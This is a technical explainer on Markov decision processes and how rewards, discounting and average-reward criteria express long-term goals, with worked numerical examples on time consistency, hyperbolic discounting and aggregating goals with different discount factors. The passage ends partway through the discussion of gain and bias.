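# What long-term value in a Markov decision process can and cannot express

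## Markov decision processes, rewards and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent is in some state and picks an action. The action earns a reward and leads, perhaps randomly, to a new state. Both the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. The model came from operations research in the 1950s, and people now use it in ecology, economics, healthcare and telecommunications. It is also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act.

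A Markov decision process can represent a goal only through numerical rewards. Someone assigns a reward to each step, a formula adds up the rewards over time, and the expected total ranks the possible ways of behaving. A goal can be anything a person wants, so this single number may not capture all of it. Working out how much it captures requires exact definitions, and a small example helps to test them.

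### States, actions and policies

In the round-trip example, an agent repeatedly leaves home on one of two trips. The short trip takes one step, yields a reward of 1 and ends back at home. The long trip takes three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 4, and passes through two middle states before returning home. Once the agent starts the long trip, it must complete it.

A state is a description of the situation at one step. This example has three states: home, the first middle state and the second middle state. An action is an option open to the agent in a state. The agent has two actions at home and one in each middle state. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For any s and a, these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′.

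Every transition in the round-trip example is certain, but transitions in a Markov decision process can also be random. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans with a battery that is either high or low. If the robot searches when its battery is high, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. If it searches when its battery is low, the battery may run out, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

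The Markov property means that, given the current state and action, what happens next does not depend on earlier history. The textbook chapter treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. If the robot's battery wore out with age, for example, the state would have to include the battery's age. Including the entire past in the state always secures the property, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, but such a state soon becomes computationally demanding to work with.

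A policy is a rule for acting, defined as a function π(a | s) that gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. "Always short" and "always long" are two policies for the round trip, and tossing a coin at home each time is a third.

### Rewards and returns

The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state, or, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, put it, on the agent's most recent experience. Its general form is R(s, a, s′). Averaging over the possible next states gives the expected reward for an action:

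R(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

In the round-trip example, a bonus for every tenth short trip would not be a Markov reward, because the home state contains no count of past trips. Adding a counter to the state would make it one. Murphy gives a more practical case from the video game Minecraft, where it can be hard to tell from one moment of play whether an agent has achieved a goal such as shearing a sheep. The researchers who built the MineDojo simulator therefore trained a reward function that takes the last several frames as input.

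Designers choose rewards so that an agent achieves the goal by maximizing its total reward. For a maze, they often give −1 per step until the agent gets out, and for chess, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding subgoals. A chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game.

The return is the total of the rewards along one course of events. Some tasks end by themselves, as a game of chess does, and then a plain sum will do. Other tasks go on without limit. A reward of +1 at every step would then add up to infinity, and so would a reward of +2, which leaves no way to compare them. The usual remedy is discounting. With rₜ for the reward that the action at step t earns, the discounted return is

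Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite. A constant reward of 1, for example, gives a sum of 1/(1 − γ). The same formula covers tasks that end, provided the agent then stays forever in a final state where every reward is 0. (Many authors, including Sutton and Barto, write rₜ₊₁ for the reward written here as rₜ, but the difference is only in notation.) The choice of γ matters, and some formulations use the average reward per step instead of discounting. For now, γ is 0.9.

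It will be useful later that the return contains itself one step on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

### Values and the Bellman equation

Since transitions and policies can both involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different occasions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return, that is, the probability-weighted average:

Vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

This is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from there on. The action value fixes the first action as well:

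Qπ(s, a) = Eπ[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Here the agent takes action a first, whatever π would have recommended, and follows π afterwards.

Working out infinitely many terms by hand would be hopeless, but the recursion for the return carries over to values and gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)]

The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted expected value of the state it leads to. Each state has one such equation, and for γ below 1 the value function is the only function that satisfies all of these equations.

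For the policy "always short" the only state that matters is home, and the equation reads V = 1 + 0.9V. So V = 10. For "always long" there are three equations:

V(home) = 0 + 0.9 V(first middle)
V(first middle) = 0 + 0.9 V(second middle)
V(second middle) = 4 + 0.9 V(home)

Substituting each equation into the one above it gives V(home) = 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 V(home), so V(home) = 3.24/0.271, or about 11.96. The values of the middle states are about 13.28 and 14.76. They are higher than home's because the reward of 4 is closer, even though leaving the first middle state gives no reward.

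A state's value can also be lower than its immediate reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent that moves at random on a grid of 25 squares, again with γ = 0.9, and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. One special square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because leaving it takes the agent to a square where it will probably hit the edge. Another gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3, because it takes the agent to a better square.

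An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy, in every state at once. It is not obvious that such a policy should exist, but for discounted return every finite MDP has one, and at least one optimal policy involves no randomness. The optimal values satisfy their own Bellman equation, in which a maximum over actions takes the place of the average over the policy's choices:

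V∗(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′)]

This makes it easy to check whether a policy is optimal. Suppose the agent always takes the long trip, with a home value of 11.96. One short trip followed by long trips forever would give 1 + 0.9 × 11.96, or about 11.76. The long trip has the higher value, so "always long" is optimal at this discount factor. "Always short" is not optimal, because one long trip followed by short trips forever has an action value of 3.24 + 0.729 × 10 = 10.53, which is more than the 10 from taking only short trips.

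### Occupancy, and why value is linear in reward

Values have another form, which separates what the agent does from what the designer pays for it. The value from a starting state s₀ is an expected sum over time of discounted rewards. At step t, the expected reward is the sum over all states and actions of the probability of being there, times the reward for it. Swapping the order of the two sums collects everything that concerns one state and action in one place:

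Vπ(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ [Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)] R(s, a)

The quantity in square brackets counts the expected visits to a state and action, with later visits weighing less. Over all states and actions these counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns them into shares that sum to 1. The shares are the policy's occupancy:

dπ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

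Vπ(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ,ₐ dπ(s, a) R(s, a)

Up to a constant factor, value is the sum over states and actions of occupancy times reward. The occupancy depends on the policy, the transitions and the starting state, but not on the reward function.

Starting from home under "always long", the shares are about 0.369 for home, 0.332 for the first middle state and 0.299 for the second. Home gets slightly more than a third because the agent is there first. Only the last step of the trip earns a reward, so the value is 10 × 0.299 × 4, which is 11.96 again.

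For a fixed policy, then, value is linear in reward. Doubling every reward doubles the value, and if the reward is a sum of two parts, the value is the sum of each part's value. Linearity also makes it easy to calculate how large a reward must be to make one choice better than another. If the long trip gave a reward of x at the end, its value at home would be about 2.99x, so it would match the short trip's 10 when x is about 3.35 and be the better choice above that.

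This claim depends on the policy being fixed. Optimal value is not linear in reward. If only the short trip gave a reward, the best home value would be 10, and if only the long trip did, it would be 11.96. With both rewards in place, the best home value is still 11.96, not the sum, because the agent cannot be on both trips at once. Value is also not linear in the policy's probabilities. An agent that chooses its trip by a fair coin toss each time it is home has a home value of about 11.43, above the midpoint of 10 and 11.96, because the long trips take more steps and so get more than half of the occupancy.

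### Why the expected total

The classical justification for ranking policies by an average is a theorem about preferences by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and assumes that a person's preferences among them satisfy four axioms. Bowling and colleagues illustrate some of these axioms with a choice among an apple, a banana and chocolate.

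- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a judgement too, and differs from having no view.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that yields apple or chocolate to an equally weighted coin that yields banana or chocolate. The shared chance of chocolate makes no difference.
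- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some mixture of apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana for certain.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as temperatures are.

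The axioms can be disputed. Independence met with scepticism at first, and Bowling and colleagues mention that some philosophers consider the virtues of justice and mercy impossible to compare, which would violate completeness. Even if all four axioms hold, the theorem only assigns a utility to each outcome as a whole. If the outcome is a long course of events, the theorem does not guarantee that its utility is a sum of rewards, one per step.

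Reinforcement learning usually assumes that any goal can be expressed through reward. Sutton proposed this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes ...". Whether the hypothesis holds depends on further axioms about how preferences behave over time. The terms "scalar signal", "cumulative sum" and "expected value" refer to three separate operations that turn a goal into a value.

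### The chain from goal to behaviour

Set out in order, the whole sequence runs: goal, reward, return, expected value, policy, learned approximation.

| Link | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to reward | What someone wants from a course of events | A number for each step |
| Reward to return | A sequence of rewards | A number for each course of events |
| Return to expected value | A probability distribution over returns | A number for each state and policy |
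| Expected value to policy | The values of all the policies | A rule for acting |
| Exact to learned | Exact rewards, values or policies | Functions fitted to data |

The last link, approximation, is needed because exact calculation is rarely possible outside small examples. When there are too many states to practically keep a separate value for each, the learner uses a function with fewer parameters than states and adjusts it to fit the observed returns. Designers may also fit the reward to data, such as people's comparisons of behaviour, so approximation can enter near the top of the chain too.

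Each link is a kind of summary, and a summary is lossy if it gives the same result for two things that differ in a way that matters. Whether a link is lossy therefore depends on the goal as well as on the formula. If the long trip paid 3.35 instead of 4, both trips would have a home value of about 10, even though they produce different streams of income. The summary would lose nothing for someone who cares only about the discounted total. It would lose something important for someone who has to buy food at every step, because that person could live on the short trips but would starve on the long ones.

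If two goals lead to the same reward function, they lead to the same returns, values and optimal policies in the same environment. More data or a better learning algorithm would not recover the difference between the goals, because it is missing from the algorithm's input.

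## Discounting, the effective horizon and consistency over time

In the round-trip example, the long trip was better than the short one because γ was 0.9. At γ = 0.7, the short trip would have been better, giving the home state a value of 3.33, compared with 2.98 for the long trip. γ can represent quite different things, and whether this reversal reflects the goal or only the formula depends on which one it represents.

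### What γ can stand for

The simplest interpretation of γ is time preference, since a person may want good things sooner. In that case γ is as much a part of the goal as the rewards are. Two people who disagree about γ want different things, and observing the environment would not resolve their disagreement.

γ can also be the chance that the process continues. Suppose that after every step there is a probability of 1 − γ that everything stops, perhaps because somebody switches the robot off. The agent then collects the reward at step t only if the process survives that long, which has probability γᵗ, so the expected plain sum of rewards equals the discounted return. The goal here contains no preference about timing. γ describes the world, and a designer could remove it from the return by giving every action a probability of 1 − γ of leading to a final state with no further rewards. Dewanto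 and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. A robot that is likelier to break down on stairs would need a discount factor that varies with its situation.

If the rewards are payments of money, γ can express an interest rate. At an interest rate of i per step, a payment of 1 at the next step is worth 1/(1 + i) now, so γ = 1/(1 + i). A γ of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 1.01% per step. γ is then a price, and the agent's wishes do not determine it. Reducing the payments to a discounted total also loses less if the agent can borrow. The person who had to buy food at every step could live on the long trips if a bank would lend against the payment at the end.

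Many tasks involve none of these things, and the designer adds γ only to keep the return finite. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting and treat γ as part of the solution method, not the problem. Discounting also ensures that repeatedly applying the Bellman equation converges to the optimal values from any starting estimates, because each round multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. A low γ can make learning easier too.

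Strictly, then, γ is part of the goal only when it represents time preference. When it represents a chance of termination or an interest rate, it describes the circumstances in which the agent pursues the goal, so a wrong value is a factual mistake. When it is just a mathematical device, it is part of neither the goal nor the circumstances. It enters the return in the same way in every case, so a Markov decision process with γ = 0.99 does not indicate which case applies.

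Designers could also leave γ out and let the environment's own rewards and risks express any preference for early or late rewards, a proposal discussed in *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). This allows more complicated preferences about timing than a discount factor does. But it works only in environments where the expected total of the remaining rewards shrinks towards zero, and designers lose a convenient way to adjust how far ahead the agent looks.

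### The effective horizon and the choice of policy

The effective horizon is the sum of all the discount weights, 1/(1 − γ). It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. If γ is the agent's chance of surviving each step, the effective horizon is also the expected number of rewards the agent collects.

The effective horizon is a time scale, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, the steps after the first 100 carry about 37% of the total weight. Dewanto and Gallagher bound the error from ignoring all rewards from step τ onwards. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, the error is at most γ^τ r_max/(1 − γ). Bringing this bound below 1% of the largest possible return at γ = 0.99 requires counting 459 steps, more than four times the effective horizon.

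For the round trip it is easy to find exactly where γ changes the decision. Always taking the short trip has a home value of 1/(1 − γ), and always taking the long trip has a home value of 4γ²/(1 − γ³). Multiplying both by 1 − γ³ shows that the long trip wins when

4γ² > 1 + γ + γ²

that is, when 3γ² − γ − 1 > 0. The positive root is γ = (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.768. Below this value the short trip is optimal and above it the long trip is. All finite Markov decision processes follow a similar pattern: Dewanto and Gallagher cite a result from the 1960s that the discount factors from 0 to 1 fall into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. (The last interval, which reaches up to 1, matters for the theory of average reward.)

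A second example shows how strongly γ limits patience. The agent can earn 1 per step from now on, or wait D steps without reward and then earn 2 per step forever. The first option is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second is worth 2γᴰ/(1 − γ), so waiting is better when 2γᴰ exceeds 1. The agent accepts a wait of at most 6 steps at γ = 0.9 and at most 68 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99 it therefore turns down a wait of 69 steps, even though the total undiscounted reward from waiting would equal that of the first option after 138 steps and exceed it by a growing amount from then on.

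The longest wait the agent will accept grows slowly with the later reward. If the agent could earn a million per step after the wait, instead of 2, it would still accept no more than 1,374 steps at γ = 0.99. The longest acceptable wait is roughly the effective horizon times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later reward to the immediate one.

Whether refusing the 69-step wait is a mistake depends on why the discount factor is 0.99. If each step carries a 1% risk that everything ends, refusing is sensible, because the agent has slightly less than an even chance of surviving the wait and a doubled reward does not make up for that. If the designer chose 0.99 to make a sum converge, the agent gives up a permanent doubling of its reward for a reason unrelated to what anyone wanted.

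### Why geometric weights keep a plan stable

The weights γᵗ are called geometric (or exponential, in continuous time), and many other weights are possible. The main argument for geometric weights is that an agent using them does not change its plans merely because time has passed.

Suppose an agent makes the best possible plan today and reconsiders it n steps later. When the agent made the plan, the rewards still to come had weights γⁿ, γⁿ⁺¹, γⁿ⁺² and so on. They now have weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Every weight has grown by the same factor, and multiplying all values by a positive constant does not change their ranking, so the continuation that was best when the agent made the plan is still best. Weights with this property are called time-consistent.

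Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person will stick to an original plan for spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time, assuming their tastes and means turn out exactly as expected. When the weight of a future date depends only on how far away it is, the person will in general stick to the plan only if the weights are geometric. In Strotz's illustration, someone decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. In 1957 they will keep to that decision only if the relative importance of the two years is still the same.

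The condition that weights depend only on distance is essential. Strotz contrasts it with weights attached to calendar dates. A person may look forward to drinking champagne on a certain date because it is a birthday, and this reason does not get stronger or weaker as the date approaches. Lattimore and Hutter cover both cases in one theorem for discrete time. In it, an agent at step k can give any weight d(k, t) to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if its weights at each later step are its original weights for the remaining steps, rescaled by a common factor.

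Sufficiency follows from the argument about rescaling. For necessity, consider a choice between a reward of r₁ at step t₁ and a reward of r₂ at a later step t₂. The agent prefers the earlier reward when r₁/r₂ is greater than the ratio of the weights, d(k, t₂)/d(k, t₁). If this ratio changes between one moment and another, one can pick rewards for which r₁/r₂ lies between the old ratio and the new one, and the agent will reverse its decision. If weights depend on delay alone, the ratio of each weight to the one before must therefore be the same at every delay, which leaves only 1, γ, γ², …

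| Scheme | Weight at step k on a reward at step t | Depends on delay alone? | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γᵗ⁻ᵏ | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | Yes | No |
| Constant horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | Yes | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | No | Yes |

An agent with a constant horizon, which plans H steps ahead and replans at every step, can put off a reward forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. With H = 2, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it goes on this way without ever collecting the reward. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, the rewards at the first three steps are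 worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6075, and later ones are worth less, so the agent plans to take the reward at the third step and does so.

Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, measured by its original weights, is at most about the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding errors in γ and cutting off geometric weights at a great enough depth therefore have little effect. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, and this rarely seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

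### Stationary preferences

Another argument for geometric weights starts from a person's preferences at a single moment. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over infinite consumption streams imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. The most important postulate is stationarity. If two streams begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving the rest one period earlier does not change which stream the person prefers.

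*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) repaired gaps in Koopmans's mathematics. The repaired version assumes stationarity, that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later consumption, and several technical conditions. A person whose preferences satisfy all of these ranks consumption streams by a sum of utilities with geometric weights, and the preferences determine a unique discount factor between 0 and 1.

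Two of the theorem's technical conditions are that the first period can make a difference and that consumption in the sufficiently remote future matters little. Someone who judged a stream only by its long-run average would violate both. The theorem therefore does not show that such a person is irrational, since it assumes that the far future counts for little.

Stationarity also differs from time consistency in that it compares preferences a person has today, while time consistency compares today's preferences with tomorrow's. Stationarity implies time consistency only when combined with time invariance. As *Time consistency and stationarity* explains, time invariance means that if you now prefer one thing in n days to another in m days, you will still have that preference, with the same delays, when you choose on a later day. The fixed lifetime in the table is time-consistent but has neither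 of the other two properties, because its end date stays fixed while the agent gets closer to it.

The distinction shows up in people's behaviour. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) ran experiments that tested the three properties separately. At least half of the subjects were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the subjects who changed their minds had stationary preferences. Changing one's mind is therefore weak evidence of non-geometric weights, because a person's way of discounting may differ between dates.

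### A preference reversal under hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means less patience. Economists often use it to describe the many people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day.

Take κ = 1 and measure time in days. Seen from 30 days before the earlier payment, the two options are worth

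100/31 ≈ 3.23 and 110/32 ≈ 3.44

so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the day of the earlier payment they are worth

100/1 = 100 and 110/2 = 55

and the person takes the $100. The switch occurs nine days before the earlier payment, when both options are worth exactly 10. Nothing about the payments has changed. The extra day of waiting cost only about 3% of the value when it was a month away, and costs half of the value when it starts now. With geometric weights, each comparison is between 100 and 110γ, at any distance, so a person with γ above 10/11 always waits and a person with γ below it never does.

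Hyperbolic discounting undermines the method of calculating a plan as well as the plan itself. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) attributes the consistency of exponential discounting to its multiplicative property, meaning that the weight for a delay of m + n steps is the weight for m steps times the weight for n steps. Hyperbolic weights lack this property, and Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, no longer holds. With hyperbolic weights, the recursion behind the Bellman equation has no equivalent that uses a single value per state.

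The practical result is often procrastination. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who can either endure the hardship of quitting and later die peacefully, or never quit and die painfully. The smoker always plans to quit later and never does.

Strotz describes two strategies for people who know they are inconsistent. One is precommitment, which means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz, for example, had his annual salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by being paid sooner. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

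Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game between the agent's successive selves. In one example, the agent can take a safe option or continue to a second choice between two results. By its present weights, the safe option is worth 8 and the two results are worth 9 and 5. The agent's weights will be different at the second choice, and it will pick the result that is now worth 5, so it should take the safe option. A policy from which no later self wants to deviate always exists in their setting, but there can be several. For the growing reward and a horizon of two steps, there are exactly two such policies. One collects at odd steps and the other at even steps, and they yield different amounts of reward. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

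### Two goals with different discount factors

Geometric weights solve the problem for an agent with one goal, but not for an agent with two goals that call for different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with a single-state example in which an agent chooses at every step between work and play. Playing earns 0.5 towards the play goal, which has a discount factor of 0.5 because the pleasure of play is mostly immediate. Working earns 0.3 towards the work goal, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted returns.

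| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent is in the same state with the same discount factors, so it makes the same calculation and plays again. It never starts working, and its total is 1.00, the lowest in the table.

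Comparing the two actions at a single step shows the reversal. At a delay of t steps, playing adds 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ to the total and working adds 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. For the current step that is 0.5 against 0.3, for the next step it is 0.25 against 0.27, and work stays ahead at every later step. The agent therefore prefers to play now and work later, but when each later step arrives, it prefers to play again. Although each goal's weights are geometric, a sum of two geometric sequences with different factors is not. If a single reward were weighted by the average of 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ, the weight would fall by 30% over the first step and by about 24% over the second, and the rate of decline would approach 10%. This is the same declining impatience as in hyperbolic discounting.

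No single Markov reward can produce the best plan here. With one state, a Markov reward consists of one number for play and one for work, and the agent should always choose the action with the higher number. Playing exactly once requires some memory of having played.

### The theorem and its premises

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. He considers preferences over what happens if an agent starts in a given state and follows a given policy, and imposes four requirements on them.

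- Each goal's preferences and the joint preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Each goal's preferences and the joint preferences are dynamically consistent. The ranking of two policies that start with the same action is the same before this action as after it.
- If every goal is indifferent between two options, so are the joint preferences. This is Pareto indifference.
- The method of combination works for any set of goals that meet these conditions, including goals with different discount factors, and every goal has some influence on the result.

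No joint preferences satisfy all four. The proof calculates the same difference in value in two ways. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the axioms and Pareto indifference imply that the joint value is a weighted sum of the goals' values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂ (plus a constant). Dynamic consistency implies that the joint value also obeys a Bellman equation with some discount factor γ of its own. Now take two policies that begin with the same action, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between their values for each goal after that action. Discounting each goal separately and then adding gives the left-hand side below, and adding first and then discounting gives the right-hand side:

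w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

If we choose policies that have equal value under the second goal, Δ₂ is zero and γ must equal γ₁. If we instead choose policies that have equal value under the first goal, γ must equal γ₂. These requirements contradict each other unless the two goals have the same discount factor.

Several of the premises are questionable. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all the goals use the same probabilities, which is reasonable if they belong to one agent but less reasonable if they belong to several people with different beliefs. Pitis also suggests there may be a correct time preference that every goal should share. Adopting it would remove the conflict but override people's actual preferences.

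Pitis drops a less visible premise, that one can compare values between different states without regard to how the agent got there. Fixed weights rely on this premise, whereas he lets the weights depend on history. After each step, he multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1. After one step they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so playing again would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working would add 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent therefore switches to work and keeps working.

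The reward is now non-Markov with respect to the original state, but the agent does not have to remember its entire history. Adding one number per goal, the accumulated weight, to the state makes the reward Markov again. If the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent needs only a clock. This agrees with *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018), an economics paper which finds that the joint preferences of people with different discount factors can be time-consistent if one gives up time invariance and lets the joint weights change with the date.

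The remedy leaves the joint discount factor undetermined. One could use the highest of the individual factors or rescale the weights to sum to 1 at every step. Both options give the same best plan from any given history, because switching between them multiplies all the values there by the same number. However, switching changes how values compare between histories. Pitis considers the choice a normative question and leaves it open.

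A more serious objection is that consistency makes the weights at the first step determine everything afterwards, and the goal with the highest discount factor gradually outweighs the others. After ten steps, the weight of work in the example is more than 350 times the weight of play. If the steps were generations, the later ones would have to carry out the wishes of the first. Pitis finds this unacceptable and suggests relaxing consistency slightly.

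One option is to reset the weights every N steps. The first decision-maker loses little from this, since playing once and then working for 30 steps is already worth about 3.09, whatever happens later, which is more than the 3.00 from constant work. Another option, which Pitis calls historical discounting, replaces each accumulated weight at every step with η times that weight plus (1 − η) times the goal's current starting weight. He tests it on a version of the example in which the agent's preferences shift over the first ten steps, from constant play towards playing once every ten steps. With η = 0, the agent plays for five steps before it settles into the new pattern, and the plan is worth 2.635 by its preferences at the first step. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten, which is worth 3.105. With η = 1, the plan is worth the full 3.200, but the agent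 never plays again after the first step, even though its later preferences favour occasional play.

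## Average reward, bias and Blackwell optimality

Averaging rewards instead of discounting them removes γ from the objective. Two goals can no longer require different discount factors, and no effective horizon limits how long an agent will wait for something better. However, rewards received only a finite number of times have no effect on an average over infinite time. Much of the theory of long-run objectives is about how to take such rewards into account.

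### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy is its long-run reward per step:

gπ(s) = lim (1/T) Eπ[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T₋₁ | s₀ = s] as T → ∞

In the round-trip example, "always short" has a gain of 1 and "always long" has a gain of 4/3, whatever the starting state. The gain is also the sum of occupancy times reward, where occupancy is the long-run share of time spent in each state. Under "always long", each state's share is 1/3, so the gain is 1/3 × 4 = 4/3.

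The bias of a state is the lasting difference between the expected total reward from starting there and the total from earning the gain at every step. We find it by subtracting the gain from each reward and adding up the differences. For "always long" from home, the differences repeat in the cycle −4/3, −4/3, 8/3, so the running totals repeat in the cycle −4/3, −8/3, 0. The totals never converge because the agent returns home exactly every third step.

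Dewanto and Gallagher avoid this problem by assuming that the process is not periodic. To cover periodic processes too, Boone and Tuynman (2026), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define the bias as a Cesàro limit, which is the limit of the average of the running totals. This gives home a bias of −4/3. An Abel limit gives the same answer. It weights the difference at step t by γᵗ, sums the results and then lets γ approach 1. For home, the weighted sum is −(4/3)(1 + 2γ)/(1 + γ + γ²), which tends to −4/3.

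The same calculation gives a bias of 0 for the first middle state and 4/3 for the second. An agent in the second middle state is therefore 8/3 ahead of an agent at home. It is two steps closer to the payment, and each step is worth 4/3 on average.

Gain and bias together satisfy a Bellman equation without a discount factor. If the gain is the same from every state, the equation is

g + b(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) b(s′)]

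For "always long" the three equations hold as follows:

home: 4/3 − 4/3 = 0 + 0
first middle: 4/3 + 0 = 0 + 4/3
second middle: 4/3 + 4/3 = 4 − 4/3

Adding the same constant to every bias gives another solution, so the equation determines only the differences between biases. The full definition also requires the biases to average zero over the long run, as −4/3, 0 and 4/3 do.

For an optimal policy, the equation again takes a maximum over actions instead of an average. At home, the right-hand side is 0 + 0 for the long trip and 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 for the short trip. The gap of 1/3 is the permanent loss from taking one short trip, which uses a step worth 4/3 on average but yields only 1.

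In some environments the gain depends on the state, for example because the agent can get stuck in a region with low rewards. A separate equation for the gain then comes first:

g(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

Only the actions that reach this maximum compete in the equation for the bias.

### How discounted value splits into gain and bias

Every reward is the gain plus a difference from the gain. The discounted sum of a constant g is g/(1 − γ), and the discounted sum of the differences tends to the bias as γ approaches 1. Therefore

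Vπ(s) = gπ(s)/(1 − γ) + bπ(s) + terms that vanish as γ → 1

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to a 1962 paper by the statistician David Blackwell. For "always long" from home at γ = 0.9, the first two terms give 13.33 − 1.33 = 12.00, and the exact value is 11.96. At γ = 0.99, they give 132.000, and the exact value is 131.996. The approximation is poor at γ = 0.5, where the two terms give 1.33 and the exact value is 1.14.

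In the expansion, one unit of gain counts as much as 1/(1 − γ) units of bias, which is 10 units at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. "Always long" has 1/3 more gain than "always short" and 4/3 less bias at home. The two should therefore be about equally good when (1/3)/(1 − γ) = 4/3, or γ = 0.75. The exact switching point was 0.768.

Multiplying the expansion by 1 − γ gives the discounted value per unit of weight. For a fixed policy in a finite Markov decision process, this converges to the gain g, the average reward, as γ approaches 1. At every γ, averaging the discounted values over states, weighted by the long-run share of time spent in each, gives exactly g/(1 − γ). The three values under "always long" were 11.96, 13.28 and 14.76, and their average is 13.33.

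### What the gain leaves out

Suppose the agent receives a one-time reward of −100 before its first long trip. Its gain is still 4/3, since a single loss of any finite size, divided by an ever larger number of steps, tends to zero. Its bias falls from −1.33 to −101.33.

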